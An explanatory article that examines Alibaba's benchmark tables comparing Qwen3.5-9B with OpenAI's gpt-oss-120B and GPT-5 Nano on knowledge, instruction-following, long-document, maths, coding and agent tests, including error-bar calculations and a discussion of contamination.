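# How Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5 Nano

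## What did Alibaba release, and which models did it compare?

Qwen3.5-9B is a small language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released on 2 March 2026. In Alibaba's own table of text tests, it outscored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model about thirteen times its size, on 14 of the 22 tests with scores for both. It scored lower on the other eight, including all four in the table's maths and coding group. For tests with images, documents and video, Alibaba compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano instead, and Qwen3.5-9B scored higher on all 36 tests with scores for both.

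The scores come from a model card published by Qwen, the Alibaba team that builds the models. A model card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its design, settings and results. Alibaba chose the tests and the rival models and ran its own models on those tests, so the counts above depend on its choices.

### The four Qwen3.5 models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often parts of words. It works out each new token from the ones before it, using numbers it learned in training, called parameters. The "9B" in Qwen3.5-9B means that the model has about nine billion of them. Other things being equal, a model with more parameters can hold more knowledge but needs more memory to run, so developers take notice when a small model outscores a large one.

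Qwen (2026) released the Qwen3.5 family in three batches: a model with 397 billion parameters on 16 February, three medium-sized models on 24 February, and the 9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B models on 2 March. All are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run the models on their own machine. The Apache 2.0 licence also permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Qwen's files for the 9B on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, total 19.3 GB.

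The four small models accept text, images and video, and answer in text. Their context length, the limit on question and answer combined, is 262,144 tokens. *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, classes all four as dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

They also have a thinking mode, in which the model writes its reasoning before it answers. It is on by default in the 9B and 4B. The reasoning can be long. Qwen's sample code allows up to 81,920 tokens for a reply to a text question with thinking on, and up to 32,768 for a reply about an image with thinking off.

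Qwen compared only the 9B and the 4B with OpenAI's models. It published a separate table that compares the 2B and 0.8B only with older Qwen models. Qwen recommends the 2B for prototyping, research and fine-tuning on particular tasks.

### The OpenAI models

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released gpt-oss-120B and the smaller gpt-oss-20B on 5 August 2025, announcing them in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). They are open-weight too, under the same Apache 2.0 licence, but they handle only text. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the sizes in the names are approximate. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, so they use only a small share of their parameters (the active parameters) on any one token.

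GPT-5 Nano followed two days later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists it as the smallest of three GPT-5 models, at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for the full GPT-5. Developers cannot download the model and have to use it through OpenAI's online service. OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters it has, so its size cannot be compared with Qwen3.5-9B's.

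| Model | Released | Parameters | Input | Context length (tokens) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 March 2026 | about 9B, all active | text, images, video | 262,144 | open-weight |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 August 2025 | 116.8B, 5.1B active | text | 131,072 | open-weight |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5 August 2025 | 20.9B, 3.6B active | text | 131,072 | open-weight |
| GPT-5 Nano | 7 August 2025 | undisclosed | text, images | 400,000 | OpenAI's service only |

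OpenAI's counterpart to thinking mode is a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort. GPT-5 models also have a minimal level for quick replies, and they default to medium. A score for one of these models is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the effort level, because the setting can change the score a lot. On AIME 2025, a math competition for strong school students, OpenAI measured gpt-oss-120B at 50.4% with low effort, 80.0% with medium and 92.5% with high, all without tools.

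Both OpenAI models were almost seven months old when Alibaba released the small Qwen models, and neither was OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Alibaba chose stronger rivals for its larger models. DeepLearning.AI, an education company that also publishes AI news, reports in *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* that Alibaba compared its 397-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.2 and its medium-sized models with GPT-5 mini.

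### How a benchmark produces a percentage

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. The tester gives each task to the model, marks the answer right or wrong, and reports the percentage of right answers. On a test of 200 questions, each answer is worth half a percentage point, so a lead of a few tenths of a point is smaller than one answer and isn't meaningful.

Marking methods vary between benchmarks. In a multiple-choice test, a program has to find the chosen option in the model's reply. For MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, OpenAI did this by stripping the formatting from each reply and searching for the word "Answer" in various translations. A typical programming test runs the model's code and checks whether it gives the right output. Other benchmarks, such as MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of instructions over a long conversation,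 use a second language model as the grader. OpenAI found that the benchmark's default grader, the older model GPT-4o, often misjudged replies, so it used its o3-mini model instead for its own figures.

Some rows in Alibaba's tables use a measure other than the share of correct answers. The row for the translation test WMT24++, for example, shows the average score on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality, across 55 languages.

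### Two tables with different rivals

Alibaba's text table has 26 rows, one for each test. Its columns are the two gpt-oss models, two older Qwen models, and the new 9B and 4B. Four of the tests measure how well a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps with software tools. The OpenAI columns are blank for those four, which means the scores are "not yet available or not applicable", according to a note under the table. That leaves 22 tests to compare.

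| Group in the text table | Tests with both scores | Qwen3.5-9B higher | gpt-oss-120B higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and science | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Following instructions | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Long documents | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Maths and coding | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Languages other than English | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent tasks | 0 | – | – |
| Total | 22 | 14 | 8 |

The total of 14 to 8 depends heavily on which tests Alibaba included. Eight rows are multilingual and four are in the maths and coding group, where gpt-oss-120B won every time. Four of the 9B's wins (MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Redux, MMMLU and MMLU-ProX) are on revisions or translations of one general-knowledge exam, MMLU, so they are not independent. The total also counts narrow and wide wins equally. In eight of the 22 rows the two models are less than two points apart, with the 9B ahead in five and gpt-oss-120B in three. The widest gap is on a coding test,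 where gpt-oss-120B leads by 17.1 points.

The 9B has a clearer advantage over gpt-oss-20B, which is still more than twice its size. It scores higher on 19 of the 22 rows, including both contests in the maths and coding group, and scores lower on one instruction-following test and the two coding tests.

The visual table has 44 rows and compares Qwen's models with different rivals, namely GPT-5 Nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and an older Qwen vision model. Eight rows have no score for GPT-5 Nano. Three of them test locating things in space, two involve video, and three test operating a computer or phone from screenshots. Qwen3.5-9B beats GPT-5 Nano in all of the other 36. In three of those, Qwen's models have two scores, with and without a code-running tool, and the 9B is ahead with either score.

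No OpenAI model appears in both tables. The gpt-oss models cannot take images, so they could not be in the visual table. Alibaba left GPT-5 Nano out of the text table, although OpenAI had published text scores for it at launch, including on science questions and competition maths. The 9B outscored GPT-5 Nano on every test where Alibaba compared them, but those tests were all visual, so Alibaba's tables don't show which model is better at text.

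### Reception

The simplest version of this result spread furthest. On the day of the release, the technology news site VentureBeat ran a story with a headline that the 9B "beats" gpt-oss-120B. The article limited the claim to "key third-party benchmarks", including multilingual knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Third parties wrote many of the tests, but the scores came from Alibaba.

VentureBeat's article compared the 9B with gpt-oss-120B on two tests. The 9B scored higher on both, with 81.7 to 80.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 81.2 to 78.2 on MMMLU. For maths, the article quoted the 9B's 83.2 on the February 2025 problems of HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, and took it as proof that "high-level STEM reasoning no longer requires massive compute clusters". It gave no rival's score on that test, where gpt-oss-120B has 90.0 in Alibaba's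 table. The article quoted no coding scores, but it advised companies to favour tasks whose results they can check automatically. Its leading examples were coding and maths, where gpt-oss-120B scores higher than the 9B in the same table.

VentureBeat also described the small models as a mixture-of-experts design, but the design details on Qwen's model card for the 4B don't include one. The mistake is understandable because the card opens with a list of features for the whole Qwen3.5 family, and that list includes mixture-of-experts.

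Developers were enthusiastic. VentureBeat quoted Paul Couvert of Blueshell AI, who called the 9B "as good as GPT OSS 120b" at a thirteenth of the size. Elon Musk praised the models' "impressive intelligence density" in a reply on X, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba's open-source lightweight Qwen models draw Musk's attention* (2026).

DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* matched the table more closely. It reported that the 9B was ahead of gpt-oss-120B on most language tests "except reasoning and coding tasks". It also noted that the two smallest models came without comparison scores, and that Alibaba had not disclosed its training data or methods.

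The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, had tried the 9B, 4B and 2B and found them "notably effective considering their tiny sizes". This was an impression from use, not a measurement. Most of the post was about the resignation of Junyang Lin, the lead researcher on Qwen, within two days of the release, and the departure of several colleagues. Willison thought a reorganisation inside Alibaba might have prompted the resignation, but had not confirmed this, and worried that Qwen3.5 would be the team's last family of models. Alibaba has since released a Qwen4 model with open weights, which TechNode reported on 4 December 2026 in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*.

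## Does Qwen3.5-9B beat gpt-oss-120B on science, instructions and long documents?

In Alibaba's table, Qwen3.5-9B scores higher than gpt-oss-120B on eight of nine English-language tests of knowledge, instruction-following and long documents. It scores 4.5 points lower on the ninth, IFBench. Its leads range from 0.1 to more than 12 points, and several are too small, given the number of questions, to show which model is better.

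| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | answer graduate-level science questions | 81.7 | 80.1 | +1.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | answer hard exam questions in 14 subjects | 82.5 | 80.8 | +1.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | answer questions from a corrected version of MMLU | 91.1 | 91.0 | +0.1 |
| SuperGPQA | answer graduate-level questions in many fields | 58.2 | 54.6 | +3.6 |
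| IFEval | obey familiar kinds of instruction about form | 91.5 | 88.9 | +2.6 |
| IFBench | obey unfamiliar kinds of instruction about form | 64.5 | 69.0 | −4.5 |
| MultiChallenge | keep track of instructions in a long conversation | 54.5 | 45.3 | +9.2 |
| AA-LCR | reason across several long documents | 63.0 | 50.7 | +12.3 |
| LongBench v2 | answer questions about long texts of many kinds | 55.2 | 48.2 | +7.0 |

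Qwen puts one more test, C-Eval, in the knowledge group. It is in Chinese, so it belongs with the tests in other languages.

### Science and general knowledge

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions in GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") and designed them to be hard to answer by searching the web. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, even with free use of the internet and an average of over half an hour per question. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

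This made-up question is in the same style as the real ones but easier than most of them. A chemist starts with pure (S)-butan-2-ol, turns it into a tosylate with tosyl chloride in pyridine, treats that with sodium azide in DMF, and reduces the result with triphenylphosphine and water. Is the main product (A) (R)-butan-2-amine, (B) (S)-butan-2-amine, (C) an equal mixture of the two, or (D) but-2-ene? The letters R and S label mirror-image forms of a molecule. Only the azide step reverses the arrangement around the central carbon atom, so the answer is A. Someone who knows each reaction by name but forgets which one reverses the arrangement will probably pick B.

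Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a collection of benchmark code hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute, tells the model to reply in the form "ANSWER: A". It reports the share of letters that match the key, so a wrong letter gets no credit even if the reasoning was good.

Both models score above the PhD-level experts, even on the higher human figure of 69.7% that Inspect Evals quotes, but that has not been unusual for some time. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, and the best score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is now 96.3%, from GPT-6 Astra. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-120B are far enough below that score for the test to still show a real difference between them, if there is one.

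MMLU-Pro is much broader, with about 12,000 questions. Each has ten options, so guessing scores only about 10%. The 9B leads by 1.7 points on this test, while the two models are nearly tied on MMLU-Redux, at 91.1 to 91.0. Of the four English knowledge tests, the 9B has its widest lead on SuperGPQA, where both models score lowest.

### What a lead of 1.6 points means

A 1.6-point gap on a 198-question test is about three questions. The models could easily have ranked in the opposite order on another 198 questions written by the same experts to the same standard.

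Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a way to put a number on this. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that the authors could have written. The standard error is then the typical distance between a model's score on the sample and its score on the whole pool. When each answer is simply right or wrong, it is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

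where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For the 9B that is √(0.817 × 0.183 ÷ 198), or about 2.7 points. For gpt-oss-120B it is about 2.8. Either figure is larger than the lead.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is 3.9 points here. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the 9B's true lead could be anywhere from −6.1 to +9.3 points.

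That range is probably too wide, because both models answered the same questions. When one model gets a question wrong, the other often does too, so some of the luck cancels out. The amount that cancels depends on the correlation between the two sets of results, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same questions right and wrong). With a correlation of 0.5, which Miller uses in a worked example, the range for GPQA Diamond narrows to between −3.9 and +7.1. The correlation would have to reach about 0.96 before the range excluded zero. Qwen published total scores but not results by question, so readers can't calculate the actual correlation.

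Qwen3.5-9B's 81.7% is probably an average over several runs, because no single run of the 198-question test can produce that score. Getting 161 answers right gives 81.3%, and 162 gives 81.8%. Four is the smallest number of runs that can average 81.7% (647 right answers out of 792). The 80.1% for gpt-oss-120B can't come from a single run either, whoever measured it. Repeating the test is normal practice. Inspect Evals runs it four times by default, and the research group Epoch AI runs most models 16 times.

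A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Averaging repeated runs reduces the uncertainty this causes, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because every run uses the same 198. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary test whose questions range evenly from those the model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. On that test, averaging four runs halves the variance, which is the square of the standard error, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. With the same reductions, a standard error of 2.7 points would fall to 1.9 after four runs and never below about 1.6.

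The real gain from averaging runs may be smaller. Epoch AI ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond and got 55%, give or take 3 points. If that margin is a standard error, it is only slightly smaller than the 3.5 points the formula gives for a single run. Anthropic had reported 65% for the same model, and Epoch AI attributed the ten-point gap to differences in how the two organisations set up the test, which averaging can't remove.

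These scores don't show that either model is better on GPQA Diamond. A draw with a model thirteen times its size is still a good result for the 9B.

The same calculation gives mixed results for the other tests whose number of questions is known:

| Test | Questions | Lead of the 9B | 95% range, no correlation | 95% range, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | +1.6 | −6.1 to +9.3 | −3.9 to +7.1 |
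| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | +1.7 | +0.7 to +2.7 | +1.0 to +2.4 |
| IFEval | 541 | +2.6 | −0.9 to +6.1 | +0.1 to +5.1 |
| IFBench | 294 | −4.5 | −12.1 to +3.1 | −9.9 to +0.9 |
| AA-LCR | 100 | +12.3 | −1.3 to +25.9 | +2.7 to +21.9 |
| LongBench v2 | 503 | +7.0 | +0.8 to +13.2 | +2.6 to +11.4 |

Qwen3.5-9B's lead on MMLU-Pro is almost the same size as its lead on GPQA Diamond, but on MMLU-Pro 1.7 points amounts to about 200 questions, and the range stays above zero. This makes it the best supported of the small leads. All these ranges cover only chance variation from the choice of questions and from single runs, and they assume that both models took the test under the same conditions.

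### Following instructions

Qwen3.5-9B beats gpt-oss-120B on two of the three instruction-following tests and loses on the third. IFEval and IFBench rank the two models in opposite order, even though they measure nearly the same skill.

Qwen3.5-9B beats gpt-oss-120B on IFEval, 91.5 to 88.9. Each of the benchmark's 541 prompts combines an ordinary task with one or more demands about the form of the answer, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. The demands come in 25 types, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), and a short program checks each one.

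IFBench works the same way with different demands. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* because they thought IFEval no longer measured what people wanted to know, since models with as few as two billion parameters were scoring above 80% on it. They collected 58 new types of demand that a program could check, some from people who use language models and some that they wrote themselves. They attached these to real user requests from an unpublished part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and people then checked that each request and demand made sense together. The paper's version has 300 prompts, while Artificial Analysis runs one with 294.

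A made-up item might ask how to keep cut basil fresh and require each sentence to begin with the last word of the sentence before. This reply would pass: "Stand the stems in water. Water needs changing daily. Daily trimming also helps." The program compares the words on either side of each sentence break and fails the reply if any pair doesn't match, however helpful the advice is. Nonsense that follows the rule passes. Other instructions in the real test include using only words whose length is a prime number and writing two statements for every question.

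Strict marking checks only the reply as written, while loose marking also checks versions without the first or last line or some of the formatting, so that a model doesn't fail for opening with "Sure, here is your answer". The notes under Qwen's table don't specify which method was used for its figures.

The 9B scores 64.5 on IFBench, below gpt-oss-120B's 69.0 and slightly below gpt-oss-20B's 65.1. The 4.5-point gap with gpt-oss-120B deserves the same caution as the 9B's small leads, since the range in the table above just includes zero.

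Overfitting may explain why a model can lead on one test and trail on the other. Pyatkin and colleagues argue that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its 25 types of instruction better than the general skill of following instructions. When the team released IFBench, strong models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, although its tasks and marking were much like IFEval's.

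Their training experiments support this. They rewarded models for each reply that passed the checking program, and varied the demands in the training material. Adding more of IFEval's own types of demand raised scores on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench. Models trained on one range of numbers (limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for instance) and tested on another (1 to 20) also did worse than models trained on the range in the test.

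Alibaba's table shows a similar pattern. On IFEval, gpt-oss-120B and the two older Qwen models all score 88.9, but on IFBench they score 69.0, 61.5 and 51.5, a spread of 17.5 points. All four Qwen models in the table also drop further from IFEval to IFBench than either OpenAI model does. The 9B drops 27.0 points and gpt-oss-120B drops 19.9.

That would fit with Qwen's models having had more practice on demands like those in IFEval, but Alibaba has not disclosed its training data, so this can't be confirmed. The OpenAI models might instead be better at the counting and word manipulation that IFBench requires. Models can also practise for IFBench. Its creators published IFTrain, a set of 29 further types of demand with their checking programs, which developers can use as rewards in training, as *LIFT* (2026) points out. IFTrain offers practice at the same kind of exercise, though it doesn't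 contain the demands in the test.

A high score on either test also doesn't mean that the answers are good. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on these exercises, then had GPT-4.1 rate its replies while ignoring the demands about form. GPT-4.1 rated them lower than the same model's replies before training. In one extreme case, a model received a maths problem about a flower shop with a list of words to include, and it repeated the words over and over.

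On MultiChallenge, unlike IFBench, the 9B leads. Its 9.2-point margin is its second-widest among the nine tests. But Qwen's notes don't name the language model that graded the replies, and OpenAI found the default grader unreliable, so the lead is harder to rely on than its size suggests.

### Long documents

Qwen3.5-9B's average lead over gpt-oss-120B is larger on long documents than on knowledge or instruction-following. It leads by 12.3 points on AA-LCR, its widest lead on any of the nine tests, and by 7.0 on LongBench v2.

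AA-LCR stands for "Artificial Analysis Long Context Reasoning". Artificial Analysis (2025) based the test's 100 questions on sets of real documents, mostly company reports, with about 100,000 tokens in each set. Each answer depends on information from more than one place. For example, a model might have to find a figure in one report, compare it with figures in several others and do a small calculation. Undergraduates wrote the questions and had to make them hard enough that three older models failed to answer them correctly. Human testers typically got 40–60% right on their first attempt, so gpt-oss-120B's 50.7% is in the middle of the human range and the 9B's 63.0% is just above it. The best model when the test launched, OpenAI's o3, scored 69%. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, a later version, is 88.7%.

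Artificial Analysis uses Qwen3 235B, an earlier Alibaba language model, to decide whether each answer agrees with the official one. The official answers tend to be short and definite, such as a company's name and an amount of money, which leaves little room for bias towards Qwen3.5-9B even though Alibaba developed both models.

The small number of questions is a bigger problem. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, so a 12.3-point lead is statistically significant only if the two models' results are somewhat correlated. A correlation of about 0.2 would be enough, and two models reading the same documents probably have at least that. But the questions aren't fully independent, because they share 30 sets of documents and a model that misreads one set may get several answers wrong. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on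 one reading test but raised it by only a tenth on another. The 9B is probably ahead on AA-LCR, but the size of the lead is very uncertain.

LongBench v2 gives firmer evidence, because it has five times as many questions. For *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) asked 97 people to supply long texts they had read or used, and to write a four-option question about each. The texts include novels, legal documents, financial reports, code and records of conversations. In some tasks the model has to name the killer in a detective novel, or use a vocabulary book to translate from a language it has never seen. The researchers sent a question back for revision if three language models all got it right, or if a human reviewer could answer it within three minutes. They later checked a sample of 70 and estimated that about 3% of the questions had errors.

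People given 15 minutes and a search function got 53.7% right. The 9B scored slightly higher, at 55.2%, and gpt-oss-120B scored lower, at 48.2%. Models of the 9B's size have improved quickly. When the test came out in December 2024, Bai and colleagues found that models with seven to nine billion parameters scored about 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An earlier Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 27.0%, or 29.8% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 57.7%.

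Having memorized the texts is unlikely to explain much of a model's high score. When Bai and colleagues gave five models the questions without the texts, the models' scores fell to between 26% and 33%.

Part of the 9B's advantage may come from its context length, which is twice that of gpt-oss-120B. In LongBench v2, 108 of the 503 texts are longer than 128,000 words. English text usually takes more tokens than words, so none of those fits into gpt-oss-120B's 131,072 tokens. The standard procedure is to cut the middle out of texts that are too long. If Alibaba followed it, gpt-oss-120B was given incomplete texts for at least a fifth of the questions, while the 9B would have lost much less text.

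AA-LCR's document sets barely fit in gpt-oss-120B's context window. They average about 99,000 tokens by Artificial Analysis's count, and the legal ones about 117,000. That leaves gpt-oss-120B roughly 32,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer in a typical case and perhaps 14,000 in the legal ones, though these figures are approximate because each model divides text into tokens differently. The 9B has more than 140,000 tokens left. The extra room helps with very long documents, whether or not it explains the 9B's higher score. These two tests are a weaker guide to which model reads better when the text is only 20,000 words, which both can hold easily.

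## How does it compare in maths and coding?

Qwen3.5-9B scores lower than gpt-oss-120B on all four maths and coding tests in Alibaba's table. In maths it trails by about two problems per contest, which could be partly luck. In coding it trails by 17.1 and 12.3 points, which is too much for luck to explain. It also scores lower in coding than gpt-oss-20B, a much smaller model than gpt-oss-120B.

| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B |
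|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2025 | solve contest maths problems | 83.2 | 90.0 | 76.7 |
| HMMT November 2025 | solve problems from a later contest | 82.9 | 90.0 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | write programs, mostly for interview-level problems | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74.6 |
| OJBench | write programs for olympiad and university contest problems | 29.2 | 41.5 | 36.3 |

### Contest maths

HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is a high-school contest covering algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics. Each benchmark problem has a single final answer that a program can check.

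A made-up problem, easier than most real ones, is to find the probability that ten tosses of a fair coin never give two heads in a row. One way to solve it is to count the valid sequences of each length. Every valid sequence is either a valid sequence one toss shorter followed by tails, or a valid sequence two tosses shorter followed by tails and then heads. Each count is therefore the sum of the two before it: 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 144 for ten tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes, so the probability is 144/1,024, or 9/64.

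In *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a program marks such answers by turning each final answer into an algebraic expression and testing whether it equals the official one, so 144/1,024 and 9/64 both pass. A second language model also marks the answer, and a person looks at any case where it disagrees with the program. Each model attempts every problem four times, and its score is the average.

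The February 2025 contest has 30 problems, so the 9B's 6.8-point deficit amounts to two problems. Its 7.1-point deficit in November is also about two problems if that set is the same size. The 95% range for gpt-oss-120B's lead in February is −5.5 to +19.1 points, using the same method as for GPQA Diamond above and a correlation of 0.5. Pooling both contests narrows the range to roughly −2 to +16, which still includes zero.

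Even so, gpt-oss-120B is probably the better of the two at contest maths. It leads by nearly the same margin both times, and Balunovic and colleagues found that model rankings on one contest carried over well to similar ones. They also tested gpt-oss-120B at high reasoning effort and got 90.0 for February, the same score Alibaba reports.

Both models outscored the top 1% of people who took the February contest. The same researchers report 66.8% for that group and 74.2% for GPT-5 Nano with high effort, which helps fill a gap in Alibaba's text table. The 9B's 83.2% is nine points higher than GPT-5 Nano's score, but that difference is less than three problems, and the two scores come from different testers.

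The 9B also leads gpt-oss-20B by two problems in the February contest. Its lead in November is only a third of a problem, which is effectively a tie.

### Why the date of a contest matters

Contest problems and their answers soon appear online, so a model trained on text collected afterwards may have memorised some of the answers. This is called leakage or contamination. A contest held after a model's release avoids most of this risk.

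Balunovic and colleagues looked for leakage by comparing each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same contest, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. On AIME, many models did better on the older edition than expected from the human results, often by 10–20%. The largest gap, about 40%, was for a preview version of QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba model. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which the researchers attributed to the contest's lower profile.

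New contests aren't entirely free of earlier material either, because problem writers sometimes reuse ideas. The same team searched the web for the 2025 problems and found similar versions of eight from AIME and one from HMMT.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B six months after the February 2025 contest. It gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2024, but developers continue training a model after its main training run, and the data they use then can include newer problems. The February score alone therefore can't rule out that the contest problems were in the model's training data.

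The November contest is a better test because it took place three months after the model's final weights were published. The model scored 90.0 again, on problems it could not have seen unless the organisers had reused them. Its strength in contest maths therefore does not depend on memorised answers.

This doesn't prove that its February score was free of leakage, because the two contests may differ in difficulty. Other models' results don't show which was harder. In Alibaba's tables, gpt-oss-20B and three older Qwen models score four to eleven points higher in November, while GPT-5 mini scores five points lower.

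Alibaba released the 9B in March 2026, after both contests, so its training data may have included their problems. Its two scores are almost equal, so there is no obvious sign of leakage. If the November problems did leak, that helped only the 9B, and gpt-oss-120B's real lead is larger than it looks. Alibaba's table doesn't include the February 2026 contest, which would have been a stricter test because it took place only weeks before the 9B's release. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses that contest as a benchmark.

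### Writing programs

LiveCodeBench and OJBench give the model a written problem with a few sample inputs and outputs. The model has to write a program that gives the right output for every input in a hidden set.

A made-up problem might give a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers and ask for the largest total of any unbroken run. For the sample 3, −5, 4, 2, the answer is 6, from the last two numbers. A program that starts with a "best total" of zero passes the sample but wrongly returns 0 for −3, −1, −2, where the answer is −1. A program that checks every run would get that right, but the longest lists have about 20 billion runs, so it would exceed the time limit. To expose both mistakes, the hidden inputs need to include a list of only negative numbers and a very long list.

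Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *OJBench* that every model's score fell as they ran its programs on more hidden inputs, because faulty programs can pass when tested on only a few. Their benchmark averages about 32 inputs per problem. It has 232 problems, 159 from China's national programming olympiad and 73 from the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams.

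The researchers built OJBench because they considered most LiveCodeBench problems to be job-interview level, and many models scored similarly high on it. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 63.7% of a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems with low effort, but 33.3% of OJBench when writing in Python. No model reached 10% on the half of OJBench that the researchers classed as hard.

The evidence that the 9B trails is much stronger on these coding tests than in maths. On OJBench, gpt-oss-120B leads by 12.3 points, or about 29 problems, and the 95% range for that lead is 3.7 to 20.9 points even assuming no correlation between the two models' results. On LiveCodeBench, the 17.1-point gap would be statistically significant with only 50 problems, and the benchmark has several hundred.

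Size alone can't explain the result, because gpt-oss-20B, with 21 billion parameters, also beats the 9B by 9.0 points on LiveCodeBench and 7.1 on OJBench. LiveCodeBench is the only one of the 26 rows in the text table where the 9B trails all four rivals, including two older Qwen models, one of which leads by just 0.4 points.

NVIDIA's page on one of its own models, *nemotron-3-super-120b-a12b*, lists an even higher LiveCodeBench score for gpt-oss-120B, 88.0. NVIDIA labels its version of the benchmark v5 and dates the problems from August 2024 to May 2025. Its score for a larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, matches the one Alibaba reports for v6, so the two labels may refer to the same problems. If so, the 9B could be as much as 22 points behind gpt-oss-120B. Those problems are older than both models, so leakage could have helped either.

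The 9B's coding scores are low only by comparison. It solves 29.2% of OJBench. When Wang and colleagues published that benchmark in June 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a model about 26 times the size of the 9B, solved 26%, whether in Python or C++. But the programming language can matter a great deal. In Wang and colleagues' tests, o4-mini scored 46.1% in C++, almost 13 points more than in Python. In its notes, Alibaba doesn't say which language it used.

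In a separate table, Qwen gives results for three of its larger models, with 27, 35 and 122 billion parameters. All three also score below gpt-oss-120B on the coding tests LiveCodeBench and OJBench, although the 27B and the 122B beat it on the February HMMT. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on maths, science and coding problems and reports that longer reasoning helps them considerably. On Codeforces, a programming contest site with chess-style ratings, gpt-oss-120B's rating rises from 1595 at low reasoning effort to 2463 at high.

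SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in existing software, and Terminal Bench 2 tests whether it can do jobs through a command line. All three medium-sized Qwen models beat gpt-oss-120B on both, scoring 69.2 to 72.4 against 62.0 on the first and 40.5 to 49.4 against 18.7 on the second. The 9B's table includes neither test. Its coding results, which come from contest problems, are good evidence that gpt-oss-120B is better than the 9B at short, self-contained puzzles, but they don't show which of the two is better at maintaining software.

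### Agent tasks

The text table has no gpt-oss scores in its four agent rows, so it can't show whether the 9B beats those models at agent tasks. OpenAI did train gpt-oss-120B to use tools, and Qwen's table for medium-sized models includes its scores on web search tests.

That table leaves gpt-oss-120B blank on the same four agent tests, but it has scores for GPT-5 mini, the model one size up from GPT-5 Nano:

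| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 | choose the right software functions and fill in their inputs | 66.1 | 55.5 |
| TAU2-Bench | serve customers while following a company's rules | 79.1 | 69.8 |
| VITA-Bench | handle food delivery, shop and travel requests | 29.8 | 13.9 |
| DeepPlanning | plan trips and shopping under many conditions | 18.0 | 17.9 |

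The 9B is clearly ahead on three of the tests and level on DeepPlanning. Both columns are Alibaba's figures, and its notes describe the same changes to TAU2-Bench for both tables. Alibaba gives no closer comparison of the 9B with an OpenAI model on agent tasks.

*VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) gives models 66 tools and a simulated customer who reveals what they want bit by bit. A model gets credit only if it meets every requirement. The best model solved 30.0% of the 100 tasks that combine several services and 48.3% of the simpler ones. The team left out models with fewer than 32 billion parameters because it considered the benchmark too hard for them. Qwen3.5-9B's score of 29.8 is therefore surprisingly high, but Alibaba's notes don't specify which set of tasks it covers.

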